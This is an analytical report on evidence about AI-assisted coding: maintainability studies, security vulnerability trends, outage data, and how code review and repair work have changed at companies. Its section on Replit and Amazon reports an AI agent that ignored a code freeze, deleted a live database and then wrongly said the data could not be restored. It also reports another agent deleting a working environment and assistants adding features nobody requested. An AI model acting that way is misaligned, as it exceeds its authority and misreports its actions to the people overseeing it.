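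The two readings also have different consequences. Fowler's account of interest implies that confusing code does almost no harm if nobody needs to change it. If people need to change it but avoid doing so, features take longer or never get built, and a survival curve can't show that. To find out, researchers would need to give developers the code and time them while they change it.

### Handing the code to someone else

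Borg and colleagues tested this in a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to one of the resulting programs and asked them to develop it further without AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to understand or change, the new participants working on that code should have taken longer.

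Developers who took over AI-assisted code did not differ significantly in completion time or code quality from those who took over code written without AI. Further analysis suggested that any benefit to them from the earlier use of AI was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, the median participant with an AI assistant had finished 30.7% faster. On this task, AI saved time at the start without clearly creating extra work for the next developer.

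The lead researcher works for CodeScene, and the team scored code quality with CodeScene's own metric. However, completion time doesn't depend on that metric, and the team registered its design in advance. A bigger limitation is that the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so participants directed their assistants step by step and probably understood most of what they submitted. The experiment also covered only one application and one round of changes, so it doesn't show whether small maintenance problems build up over many rounds.

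The experiment also could not test whether AI makes maintenance harder by weakening developers' memory of their own code, because everyone in the second phase worked on code that someone else had written. In most teams, the person who wrote a feature is still there when it needs changing, and remembering how it works makes the change easier.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Effects that build up should be easier to see across whole projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, based on settings files in their code. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such files but had the same main programming language and similar activity, growth and age.

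They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. If warnings grow by 40 in a project that adopts Cursor and by 10 in similar projects over the same months, the method attributes the extra 30 to Cursor. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Their similar trends before adoption make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it. Developers in the comparison projects may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the estimates compare Cursor with the ordinary tools of the time.

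In the first month, adopters worked faster, making about 55% more commits than expected and adding several times as many lines, but this gain disappeared after two months. The rise in warnings and complexity lasted. Over the months after adoption, static analysis warnings averaged 30% higher than expected and code complexity 42% higher. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow, for instance because it nests one condition inside another. Duplication rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant, so this study gives little support to GitClear's most prominent finding.

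Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for changes in each project's size and speed, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. That adjusted figure is the better evidence that the code itself was harder to follow. The larger, unadjusted figures reflect how much complexity and how many warnings developers had to deal with.

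He and colleagues also estimated how complexity affects later speed, measured as the number of lines a project adds the next month. They report that doubling complexity cuts this number by 64.5%, but that appears to be an arithmetic error. Both quantities are on a logarithmic scale and the estimated coefficient is −0.718, so doubling complexity multiplies added lines by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%. By the same formula, the observed 42% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22%.

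That is a real cost, but it doesn't explain why the whole gain disappeared. In the researchers' model, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's effect. They think many developers probably became frustrated with the tool and used it less. One of their checks supports this, since the gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, and so were presumably still using it. Lines added are also a crude measure of speed, because a project can make good progress by deleting code.

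Project size may help explain why these projects fared worse than the established ones that Marchezan and colleagues studied. The typical project that adopted Cursor had only three contributors, and a small team that suddenly adds several times as much code may have nobody to simplify it. The tools have also improved since early 2025.

Data published by companies are also mixed. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated code in large companies scores lower on maintainability than human code, and that the gap widens as codebases grow. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) reports that maintainability is improving, but that developers are becoming less confident that they can change code safely. DX, which sells benchmarks to engineering teams, notes that these two measures used to rise and fall together.

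### Knowing why the code is there

Cognitive debt would produce a split like the one in DX's data, with tidier code and a team that understands it less. Storey separates this loss of understanding from intent debt, which arises when nobody has recorded why the software works as it does. In the free-shipping example, the code contains the number 50 but doesn't show whether the shop guessed that figure or a delivery contract requires it. If a developer is asked to lower the threshold, an AI tool can explain the code in seconds, but it can't supply a reason that nobody wrote down.

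For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Sixteen of the 20 said they had difficulty recovering the reasoning behind AI-generated code, and seven of those blamed missing comments or documentation. One survey respondent said that after AI had added functions nobody requested, "we lost the implementation knowledge."

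All 20 interviewees had seen AI make changes beyond what they asked for, and 11 said it sometimes acted on assumptions when the requirements were unclear. One described an assistant that invented subscription tiers without asking which features belonged in each. Code like this can work and pass its tests, but someone who later asks why a feature is in the paid tier will find that no one on the team made that decision.

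The survey asked respondents whether they agreed that AI could cause each of ten kinds of debt. Agreement was highest for people debt (73.0%), which covered harm to collaboration, learning and skills, followed by management debt (70.1%) and architecture debt (68.6%). Agreement for code debt was slightly lower, at 65.0%. With 137 volunteers, gaps this small don't establish a ranking, and the wording may have affected the order. The statement on people debt was that AI "may" have negative effects, while the one on code debt was that AI "often" makes code harder to maintain, which is a stronger claim. Still, most of these developers see risks well beyond the code itself.

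When asked for a case where AI had caused debt or other problems, 33 of 109 people described having to rewrite, correct or reverse its code. When asked for a case where AI had reduced debt, 46 of 118 said it had helped them restructure existing code. Jahan and colleagues did not ask the same questions about human code. Developers also struggle to recover the reasons behind code that a colleague wrote years ago, so we can't tell from the interviews whether AI has made this difficulty more common. But a person who writes code at least knows the reasons at the time, and colleagues can ask them while they are still on the team.

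## Does AI-written code cause more security flaws and outages?

AI-written code has introduced security flaws into published software, but researchers have confirmed only a small number of cases. The surge in vulnerability reports in 2026 comes mainly from people using AI tools to search existing software for flaws. A flaw that a programmer wrote in 2009 and an AI tool found in 2026 still needs repair, but it is not AI-generated debt.

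The evidence on outages is thinner. Survey results and one vendor's data suggest that code changes fail more often where people use AI heavily, but neither can show that AI-written code is the cause. In the best-known incidents, the main problem was what an AI agent was allowed to do.

### Tracing a published flaw to an AI tool

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Once disclosed, it usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number in a public catalogue. The entry describes the flaw but not who or what wrote the code. A Georgia Tech lab tries to supply that information with a tracker named after "vibe coding", the practice of letting AI write software while barely reading the result.

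Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes how the lab traces security flaws to AI tools. The lab collects security advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then finds the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines, much as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did for ordinary bugs, and checks it for marks left by any of 40 AI tools. The lab uses a language model to compare the fix with the suspect commit and judge whether that commit introduced the flaw or only changed the same file.

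One flaw the lab traced to Claude Code was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people operate through chat apps. OpenClaw was supposed to obey only people on an approved list, but it accepted a sender's display name as proof of identity. An attacker could change their display name to match an approved ID and gain access.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical, out of 46,831 advisories. That is 0.17% of the advisories, but only 24% of them (roughly 11,200) had a fix the lab could work from. The share among those is 0.7%.

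Even that figure is a minimum. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, explains in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the lab could not detect AI behind the remaining advisories, which does not confirm that humans made those mistakes. Some developers delete the marks the lab looks for. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to rely heavily on AI-written code, yet the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

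In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the real number of cases in open-source software is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. Zhao bases this estimate on projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical. Still, 700 cases would be only about 1.5% of the advisories the lab scanned.

Confirmed AI cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. New entries in the whole catalogue also increased, but more slowly. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 4,283 in January, 4,420 in February and 5,930 in March. The confirmed AI cases therefore rose from 0.14% of new entries in January to at least 0.59% in March.

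Zhao expects the number to keep growing with the amount of AI-written code, and notes that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in one recent month. Flaws can go unnoticed for years, so many of those published in early 2026 were in code that predates coding agents, and those in this year's AI-written code will take time to be found. Comparing the 4% with the sub-1% share of vulnerabilities therefore doesn't show that Claude Code writes safer code than people.

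### How often current models write insecure code

Tests of the models themselves don't have this delay. The best-known series comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws in code. Veracode gives models ordinary programming tasks, without telling them to write secure code, and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, eleven new models passed 56% of the security checks on average. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

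Veracode presented a 73% pass rate as a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had announced a 72% pass rate for GPT-5 Mini on its 80-task test. On a test that size, a one-point difference is less than one task, so the best score has barely changed since late 2025.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found other problems in the October results. The scores do average 62% across the 18 models, but they average 50.4% across the four types of flaw and 52.9% across the four programming languages, and Veracode doesn't explain the difference. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger set of models.

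The results differ enormously by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (user input changes a database command) | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (user input runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (user input forges entries in a log file) | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk's explanation is that a model can avoid many cross-site scripting flaws by choosing a safe standard function, which it may have seen many times, but to prevent log injection it has to follow the user's input through several functions to wherever it ends up. Vonk worries that reviewers will see fewer familiar mistakes and become less alert, while the flaws left for them to find are the hardest to spot.

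Veracode did not give programmers the same tasks, so the pass rates don't show whether AI writes less secure code than programmers do. The AI's answers were also first drafts that nobody had reviewed or tested, as were the functions that Improta and colleagues generated.

### The flood of old flaws

The CVE catalogue gained 48,150 entries in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of entries added in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to the security company VulnCheck. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning. Both counts were more than double the 2025 total, with seven weeks of the year left.

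At first, AI had little to do with the rise. Gamblin found that GitHub accounted for more than half of the growth between January and April, mainly because it was assigning CVE numbers to existing advisories that lacked them. AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of the total. Gamblin concluded that the catalogue had expanded its coverage, not that software had suddenly become worse.

That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from only 21 major software organisations, to exclude less reliable reports. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490, but the count reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, and that growing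 interest in looking for bugs may also contribute. Cornelißen reports that by November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most new entries to AI-assisted searching.

The browser Firefox shows how much of this concerns older code. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla patched in version 148, and that a newer model found 271 "legacy bugs" patched in version 150. Mozilla's developers had hundreds of extra repairs to make because AI had found flaws, not because it had written bad code. The formula for human repair hours leaves out such repairs because it starts from the number of new changes a team makes. The two kinds of repair overlap somewhat, because the same tools can also search AI-written code.

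Finding flaws now seems much faster than dealing with them. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's claim that its Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, identified more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published CVEs of any severity. Some flaws never get a CVE number and some are credited to others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many flaws are still waiting to be confirmed, fixed or disclosed.

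The shortage is mostly of people who can triage, validate and respond to reported vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarises a mid-year update from the security forum FIRST, identifies these tasks as the bottlenecks. Vulnerability reports to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rose from two to ten a week, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. Poor reports also take time, and the maintainers of the data-transfer tool cURL ended its paid bug-reporting programme in January 2026 to reduce them, according to SRLabs.

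APNIC reports that, as of mid-2026, software producers were fixing more vulnerabilities in each release but not releasing updates more often. A company that only installs updates might therefore have noticed little, while the developers who write the fixes had much more to do. These figures do not show whether the average flaw now takes longer to fix. Many organisations were already behind on fixes before the number of vulnerabilities rose. Veracode reports that 82% of organisations have security debt, meaning known flaws left unfixed.

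In May, Gamblin argued that "volume is not burden". Less than 1% of the new entries expected from GitHub and VulnCheck for the rest of the year would need immediate attention, because attackers were already using the flaw or the chance of exploitation was above 10% on a standard score. Trend Micro (2026), a security vendor, also found that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew.

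Later figures weaken the argument. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%, but at a constant share, the number of exploited vulnerabilities still doubles when the total doubles.

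Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to study newly published patches and then attack systems whose owners haven't installed them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is consistent with this. Among the exploited flaws it tracked, the share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, so a larger share were first attacked after publication. If attackers do work this way, companies have to install patches sooner, even if the number of patches hasn't grown.

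Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing which flaws to patch first based on whether attackers exploit them, how exposed the affected system is, and how much a breach would harm the business. This reduces the number of urgent repairs, but a person or program still has to sort the reports.

### Do changes fail more often in running software?

The main evidence on whether AI also causes more outages comes from surveys and from firms that sell engineering software. Researchers would ideally trace each outage to the change that caused it and record how much of that change AI wrote, but companies rarely publish such records.

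DORA, a Google Cloud research programme, surveyed nearly 5,000 software professionals in 2025 about how their teams build and release software. It measures instability with two rates (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of a change into running software) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in production.

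In 2024, DORA linked greater AI use to slower delivery and more instability. In 2025, it linked greater use to higher throughput but still to more instability, according to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*.

Both measures are shares of all deployments, so a team does not score worse merely by releasing more often. For example, if a team goes from 100 deployments a month with a 10% failure rate to 150 with a 12% failure rate after adopting AI, its monthly failures rise from 10 to 18. Five of the eight extra failures come from the added deployments and three from the higher failure rate.

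DORA's results don't provide the absolute numbers needed for this calculation. Nathen Harvey, DORA's lead, told TechTarget that the 2025 effects are relative, measured in standard deviations from the average respondent. They indicate whether failures rise or fall, but not how many more deployments fail. The throughput result also doesn't prove that teams deploy more often, because since 2024 DORA has combined deployment frequency with two measures of speed, including how quickly a team recovers from a failure.

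The survey also relies on what respondents remember and estimate. Teams that use AI the most may be under the greatest pressure to release quickly, which could cause failures with or without AI. Still, the link between AI use and instability appeared two years in a row, even as the link with throughput reversed.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports a far larger effect from its customers' records. According to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which mixes the company's own data with DORA's, incidents per pull request were up 242.7% in the company's 2026 findings, and merged pull requests per developer were up 16.2%. Together, those figures would mean almost four times as many incidents per developer.

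Pull requests had also become 51.3% larger, but that explains only part of the increase, which was still roughly 130% per changed line.

The company also reports that bugs per developer rose 54%, which works out to about 33% more bugs per pull request. Incidents per pull request rose about seven times as much, which would be odd if worse code were the only cause. Companies may have started recording smaller incidents, or the extra bugs may have been unusually serious. The percentages are also given without a starting rate. A rise from 1 to 3.4 incidents per 1,000 pull requests is the same percentage as a rise from 10 to 34, but means far less work.

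Data from DX suggest the same, as failure rates were among the emerging concerns in the second quarter of 2026, when AI wrote more than half of merged code. However, Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits in open-source projects slightly less often than human commits. That result doesn't refute the company data, because reversals are only a rough measure of outages and open-source projects often don't run the software they produce.

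Incidents probably rose both per change and in total at companies that use AI heavily. The rise in total is more likely, because making more changes at the old failure rate would be enough to cause it. The evidence for a rise per change comes from DORA's associations and vendors' customer data, so the size of that rise is unknown. Larger or more hurried changes could account for part of it.

### What went wrong at Replit and Amazon

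Individual cases can show details that the totals leave out, such as who noticed a failure and which check should have stopped it. The best-known case happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs applications from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it publicly.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin discovered the loss and questioned the agent, which wrongly replied that the data could not be restored. He recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

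The only human check was an instruction typed into a chat, which nothing in the system enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without allowing it to change the code. Lemkin and Replit's engineers had extra work because the agent could delete live data when it should not have been able to, not because of debt in AI-written code.

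Amazon's case is more contested. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon's cloud business had failed for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The company said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region of China, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to production systems.

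The two explanations are compatible. Kiro may have made a bad decision, and the permissions may have let it take effect. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but an agent can act on a poor plan before anyone has read it. Amazon responded by adding a check by another person, which adds oversight work even if the company is right that AI was not at fault.

In March, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages in its retail business, and that an internal briefing had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in the one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is correct, the engineer made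 the faulty change by hand, and searching the company's commits for signs of AI would not have found it.

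## Inside companies, has work moved from writing code to reviewing and repairing it?

At the companies researchers have studied most closely, developers submit far more code than they did before AI, and reviewers struggle to keep up. Review has grown mainly because there is more code to check, and there is little sign so far that the code is worse. It is harder to tell whether repair has grown too. Developers at one company opened many more bug fixes, but none of these studies measured the hours people spent on repairs before and after they had AI.

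### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limits on their use of its AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. It gave outside researchers its usage logs and code history but took no part in their analysis. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

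Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could use a version of difference-in-differences, the method behind the earlier estimates for Cursor in open-source projects. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the usage recorded by April 2026. The gain depended more on how much developers had used the tools than on how long they had had them. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Part of that gap may exist because productive developers use AI more, so the gap doesn't show how much light users would gain from heavy use.

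Across the whole company, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. That is 2.09 times the starting level, so the company met its target. But much of the late increase occurred among both users and non-users of AI in the same months, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. They estimate that AI raised the average to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its starting level. Estimates of the average effect of adoption also vary with the statistical method, from 14% to 42%.

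People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the average developer changed 12,505 lines a month, up from 5,246. Some of the extra lines may be padding, since AI can use more code to do the same job.

Adopting AI also raised output much more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Older projects have had more time to build up debt, which may limit what AI can do there. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

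### How review fell behind

By April 2026, the company's developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Pull requests per developer had doubled, and the number of active developers had grown by about half. The number of reviewers also grew by about half, so there were roughly twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

Waiting times lengthened through 2025 as reviewers fell behind, until the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. Delays shrank in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of changes through careful human review, not because people reviewed faster. Among changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than 73 in 2026.

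The table shows how the mix of reviews changed. Its last column multiplies each change in share by the 3.1-fold growth in pull requests to roughly estimate the change in number.

| Type of review | Share before | Share after | Approximate change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% | 3.1 times |
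| Automated review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, though a smaller share of the total. Most of the growth was in approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The company's records don't show whether people who approved a change silently had read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or hadn't read it at all.

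AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. If the changes had contained many faults, reviewers would probably have sent them back more often. The longer wait suggests that reviewers had more to read and discuss, although the AI-authored changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

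The extra volume of changes is enough to explain the growth in review at this company, and debt did not visibly drive it. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers did more work overall, but not disproportionately more fixes.

That doesn't rule out debt, because two weeks is too short for most of its effects to appear, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to change later. Thinner review could also cause debt. If developers review less thoroughly because there is more code, more faults and confusing passages may get through, and developers will have to deal with them in later years. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with generous budgets and many new projects, so others may see smaller increases in output and review.

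### More pull requests at Microsoft

Microsoft saw a similar but smaller rise in output. In early 2026 its engineers began using Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two coding agents that run in a text terminal. Most already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied active engineers who were using either agent in the week of 5 January. It used the output of engineers who never used the agents to estimate how many pull requests this group would have merged without them.

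The early adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers reran the method as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but that drop could be due to chance. By contrast, open-source projects that adopted Cursor had lost their extra speed after two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their study covered newer tools and because it followed the same engineers over time rather than whole projects.

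More merged changes usually mean more review, but the researchers did not measure hours, and they left open whether the extra changes made the software better. All three work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. In a separate internal survey, one senior developer described reviewing other people's pull requests or going to meetings during the 10 to 15 minutes an agent took to finish a task. The agent created more code to review, but it also gave this developer more time for review.

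### What reviewers say has changed

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a company they don't name, though all four researchers worked at Microsoft and refer to the company studied as their own. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose because they reviewed a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on the company's code. They received 2,590 usable responses between 29 July and 21 August 2026.

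Of those who could compare their work before and after AI, 71% said their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now caught many of the small mistakes. Others had little choice because they no longer had time to read every line. Reviewers also have to ask more often whether a change is needed, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem.

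Keeping up had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and people who used AI to help them review reported no less difficulty. The next table shows whether respondents ran into particular problems more or less often than before AI. The rest of each group reported no change.

| Problem | More often | Less often | Overall direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | Worse |
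| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% | Worse |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | Worse |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | Worse |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Worse |
| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% | No clear change |
| The code ignored the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | No clear change |
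| The same mistakes kept appearing | 24% | 32% | Better |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% | Better |

Oversized changes and pressure worsened most clearly. People who said oversized changes had become more common outnumbered those who said they had become less common by more than four to one. The ratio was about three to one for pressure but only about one and a half to one for subtly incorrect code, and some aspects of quality improved. Volume therefore seems to be the larger cause of the extra burden, though reviewers also notice some decline in the code itself.

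The typical pull request also grew by just over 70% at the company whose officer ordered it to double output. The average among DX's customers rose by a similar proportion, from 42 to 72 lines. DX warns that reviewers are more likely to approve large changes without reading them properly. Larger pull requests can therefore make review less thorough, even when the code is no worse line by line.

One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have damaged the way users view their email almost all the time. The team noticed only after merging it. A change like this can pass tests and builds, so catching it depends on a reviewer who knows the rest of the product.

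Authors can't always help reviewers, because some don't know how their own AI-written code works. One interviewee said that authors who passed review comments on to their agents left all the responsibility to the reviewers. This lack of understanding is closer to cognitive debt than to bad code, and it slows review even when the change is correct.

Review also left 56% of respondents feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Most (62%) agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like a chance to mentor someone. But 43% agreed that review had become less useful for understanding the codebase and 38% disagreed, which is too close to show a change.

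The interviews and the survey disagree in places. Interviewees complained of authors who ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, whereas survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues had deliberately interviewed people with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on old code that AI handles badly. The burden may therefore fall most heavily on a small group of experienced reviewers, which a survey average would hide. The two sources also differ on pull request descriptions. Interviewees said AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for a change, but one interviewee suggested that more pull requests now had a description.

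These results are perceptions, and only 9% of the people invited to the survey gave usable answers. Developers who were frustrated with review may have been more likely to respond, which would make the problems look more common than they are. Most of the before-and-after questions went to only about 240 to 320 people, so each percentage could be off by around six points from chance alone. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI, which for some was several years earlier.

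### Where developers' time goes

A move from writing to reviewing could mean fewer hours of writing, more hours of work in total, or both. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week. When asked how they had adapted, 34% said they had set aside more time for review. The survey doesn't show how many hours respondents used to spend reviewing, or what, if anything, they gave up to do more of it.

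After adopting AI, developers at the company with the doubling target were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. Activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. These figures probably overstate how much longer developers worked, because every extra pull request leaves a timestamp even if it doesn't lengthen the working day. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* also describes studies in which developers released more software while working longer hours and fixing problems after release.

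The best-known experiments on working time come from METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The participants were open-source developers rather than company employees, but they did real tasks on projects they knew well. In the first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

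The developers had not noticed the slowdown, and afterwards estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison points out. The time they recorded covered the whole task, including any checking and correcting of the AI's work, so the trial is consistent with the idea that checking can take more time than AI saves on writing. However, the overall figure doesn't show how much of the extra time went on checking.

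That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger because some developers refused to do half of their tasks without AI and so didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged other developers from joining.

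Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while they waited. If someone starts an agent, reviews a colleague's code for 20 minutes and then returns to the agent's output, it is unclear how much of that time to count toward the first task. The same problem now affects any attempt to measure how people divide their week between writing, reviewing and repairing code.

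People's own estimates don't settle how much AI helps. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. Looking back to March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the first trial, they estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. Both results could be right, because the groups were different and value is not the same as speed. But METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in that trial had been about AI's effect, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

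### Has repair grown too?

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. The leaders estimated that their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% of the leaders said their companies released software no faster than before AI.

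InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) explains that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if companies believe they have a debugging problem. More importantly, there is no earlier figure to compare the hours with. The survey covered companies with complex, critical software, whose engineers may have spent more time debugging than writing code long before AI. If METR's developers misjudged how long their own tasks took, managers are unlikely to know their staff's debugging hours to one decimal place.

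Debugging is also broader than remediation because it includes correcting new code before submitting it, which could account for much of the 16.9 hours. The leaders' estimate that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it is more relevant. If that estimate is roughly right, whoever repairs that code later will first have to work out what it does.

Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 200 leaders responsible for releasing software and keeping it reliable, and reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing quality checks. Lightrun, too, sells debugging tools. The report gives no equivalent figure for human-written code, and debugging can take anywhere from five minutes to a week, so the percentage is little help in estimating how many hours of work AI has added.

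Records of actual work are better evidence than leaders' estimates. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports that output has increased, but bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster. That contradicts the data from the company with the doubling target, where reversal and follow-up rates stayed flat. Faros AI covers many more companies and counts incidents, which the single-company study could not. But the vendor doesn't give a starting rate for incidents, so its incident figures are hard to interpret.

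The single company's records do contain one sign that repair has grown. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, 2.1 times as many new features and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers initially averaged 2.9 bug fixes among 21.2 pull requests a month, so these increases would raise the share of bug fixes from about 14% to about 20%.

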